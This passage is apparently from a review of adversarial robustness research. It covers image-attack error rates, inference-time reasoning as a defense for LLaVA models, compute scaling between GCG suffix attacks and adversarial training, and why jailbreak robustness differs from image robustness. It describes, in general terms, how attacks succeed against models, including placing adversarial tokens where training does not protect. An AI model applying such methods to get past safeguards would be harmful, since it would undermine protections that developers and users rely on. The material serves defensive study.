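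One of its proposals was to compare how fast robust and ordinary accuracy improve. If robustness improves more slowly, the gap will grow as models become more capable. Published scores now allow a rough comparison. On ImageNet, the lowest error rate for ordinary models fell from 12.5% in 2019 to 9.0%, while the lowest error rate under attack fell from about 71% to 29%. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary error rate fell from 0.63% to 0.50%, and the error rate under attack fell from 40% to 26%. Robustness has improved faster on both datasets, in both relative and absolute terms. This is only mildly reassuring, because ordinary models had almost no room left to improve on these datasets, and AI has gained many abilities since 2019 that image classification doesn't measure.

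### More computation at inference

Another possible defense is to let a model reason longer when it is under attack. Researchers at OpenAI found that longer reasoning made language models harder to jailbreak, but it helped much less against adversarial images. On one set of these images, Attack-Bard, it reduced the attack success rate against one reasoning model only from 46% to 39%.

McDonald and colleagues explain this with their Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, which is that extra computation at inference helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. Adversarial training adds attacked images to that data, so it should make the extra computation more useful.

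To test this, they asked the three LLaVA models about the shape, color or texture of an object in four pictures, for example the shape of a soccer ball. A PGD attack tried to force a wrong answer such as "cube". In some runs the prompt also told the model to trust an accompanying text over the image, and that text gave the right answer up to five times. The table shows the average number of attack steps needed:

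| Adversarial training | 16/255, no text | 16/255, answer given five times | 64/255, no text | 64/255, answer given five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Brief | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | over 100 | over 100 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The longer prompt helped the extensively trained model most. It helped the briefly trained one mainly at the smaller budget, where the attacked images were closer to its training data. Both results fit the hypothesis. But the method is unrealistic as a defense, because the prompt already contains the answer and a real user would have no reason to ask. An attack that needs 63 steps instead of 25 also still takes little compute.

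The team's earlier test has a similar limit. Telling the model to ignore text in the image made an attack much harder, but this instruction had little effect unless the researchers had already written the beginning of the model's answer.

A second experiment used the 200 Attack-Bard images, which come from attacks on other models. Each LLaVA model chose among 30 labels, either at once or after describing the image:

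| Adversarial training | Clean, at once | Clean, after describing | Attacked, at once | Attacked, after describing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Brief | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Extensive | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

McDonald and colleagues emphasize that only the two robust models improved significantly on attacked images. The difference in improvement between the first two models is 3 points, or six images, which is too small to be convincing. The attack had no effect on the extensively trained model to begin with, and reasoning improved that model's answers on attacked images by about as much as on clean ones. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning still works once adversarial training has made the attack ineffective, but not that reasoning resists attacks by itself.

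Model size doesn't seem to replace adversarial training either. On a harder version of the task with 1,000 labels, reasoning raised accuracy on attacked images from 27.0% to 27.5% for a 90-billion-parameter model and from 13.0% to 18.0% for a 72-billion-parameter model. A 20-billion-parameter model built for long reasoning gained much from thousands of extra reasoning tokens only after its image encoder received brief adversarial training.

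### Whether attackers or defenders gain more from computation

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, led by researchers at FAR AI, measured how attackers and defenders each benefit from more computation. The team used Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. In most tasks, the model chose between two answers, such as spam or not spam for an email, so that success was easy to define. The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a text and uses gradients to improve them step by step.

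Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On movie reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training worked quickly. In each round, the team attacked 200 new texts and trained the model on 1,000 texts, some clean and some attacked. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more total computation.

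The team then asked how much attack computation A it takes to succeed 2% of the time against a model that has had D worth of adversarial training. On a logarithmic plot the relation is roughly a straight line:

$$A \propto D^{\,s}, \qquad s < 1$$

Doubling the defender's computation less than doubles the computation an attacker needs, so if both sides double theirs, the attack succeeds more often. This held for every model size in the study, but attacks on larger models needed more computation for the same amount of adversarial training. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more computation than defending it.

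That forecast extends a trend seen in fairly small models under one kind of training. The comparison also leaves out the defender's advantage of training only once, while an attacker must spend compute on each new text. However, a real attacker can change the method. Training against tokens added at the end of a text protected larger models well when the attacker inserted the tokens slightly earlier, but it did not reliably protect any model when the attacker put them at the beginning.

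### From CIFAR-10 to language models

The CIFAR-10 scores don't carry over to language models. Rando and colleagues explain that an image attack needs a limit on how much the image may change, because the right answer depends on the image. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog and the classifier answers "dog", that isn't an attack. The goal of a jailbreak is output that the model should never produce, whatever the prompt, so there is no natural limit on the prompt and no obvious counterpart to the CIFAR-10 score of 73.71%. Some attackers can even retrain a language model to remove its safeguards. Nobody studies that attack on image classifiers, because anyone who can retrain a classifier can easily make it fail.

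More attack computation also affects image classifiers and language models differently. Years of stronger attacks lowered the 2017 CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy by less than two percentage points, so that accuracy is nearly a fixed property of the network. In the language-model experiments, attacks succeeded more often the longer they ran. A success rate for a language model therefore means little unless the tester also reports how much computation the attack used.

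The forecast ceiling near 90% is even more specific to images, since it depends on the quality of generated pictures and perhaps on attacks that turn one animal into another. The attack success rate against language models in the spam test fell below 5%, while attacks still flip 21% of the leading CIFAR-10 model's correct answers. The tasks and attacks are too different for these rates to show that language models are safer.

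In both fields, adversarial training helps most against attacks like those used in training. The slow progress on CIFAR-10 justifies some of Rando and colleagues' pessimism, but it can't show that the harder problem has no solution.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer language models are generally harder to attack, but distinguish this from security in the worst case. If a model of any kind resists 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A company that keeps its model's weights private can at least notice many of those attempts and block the attacker's account.
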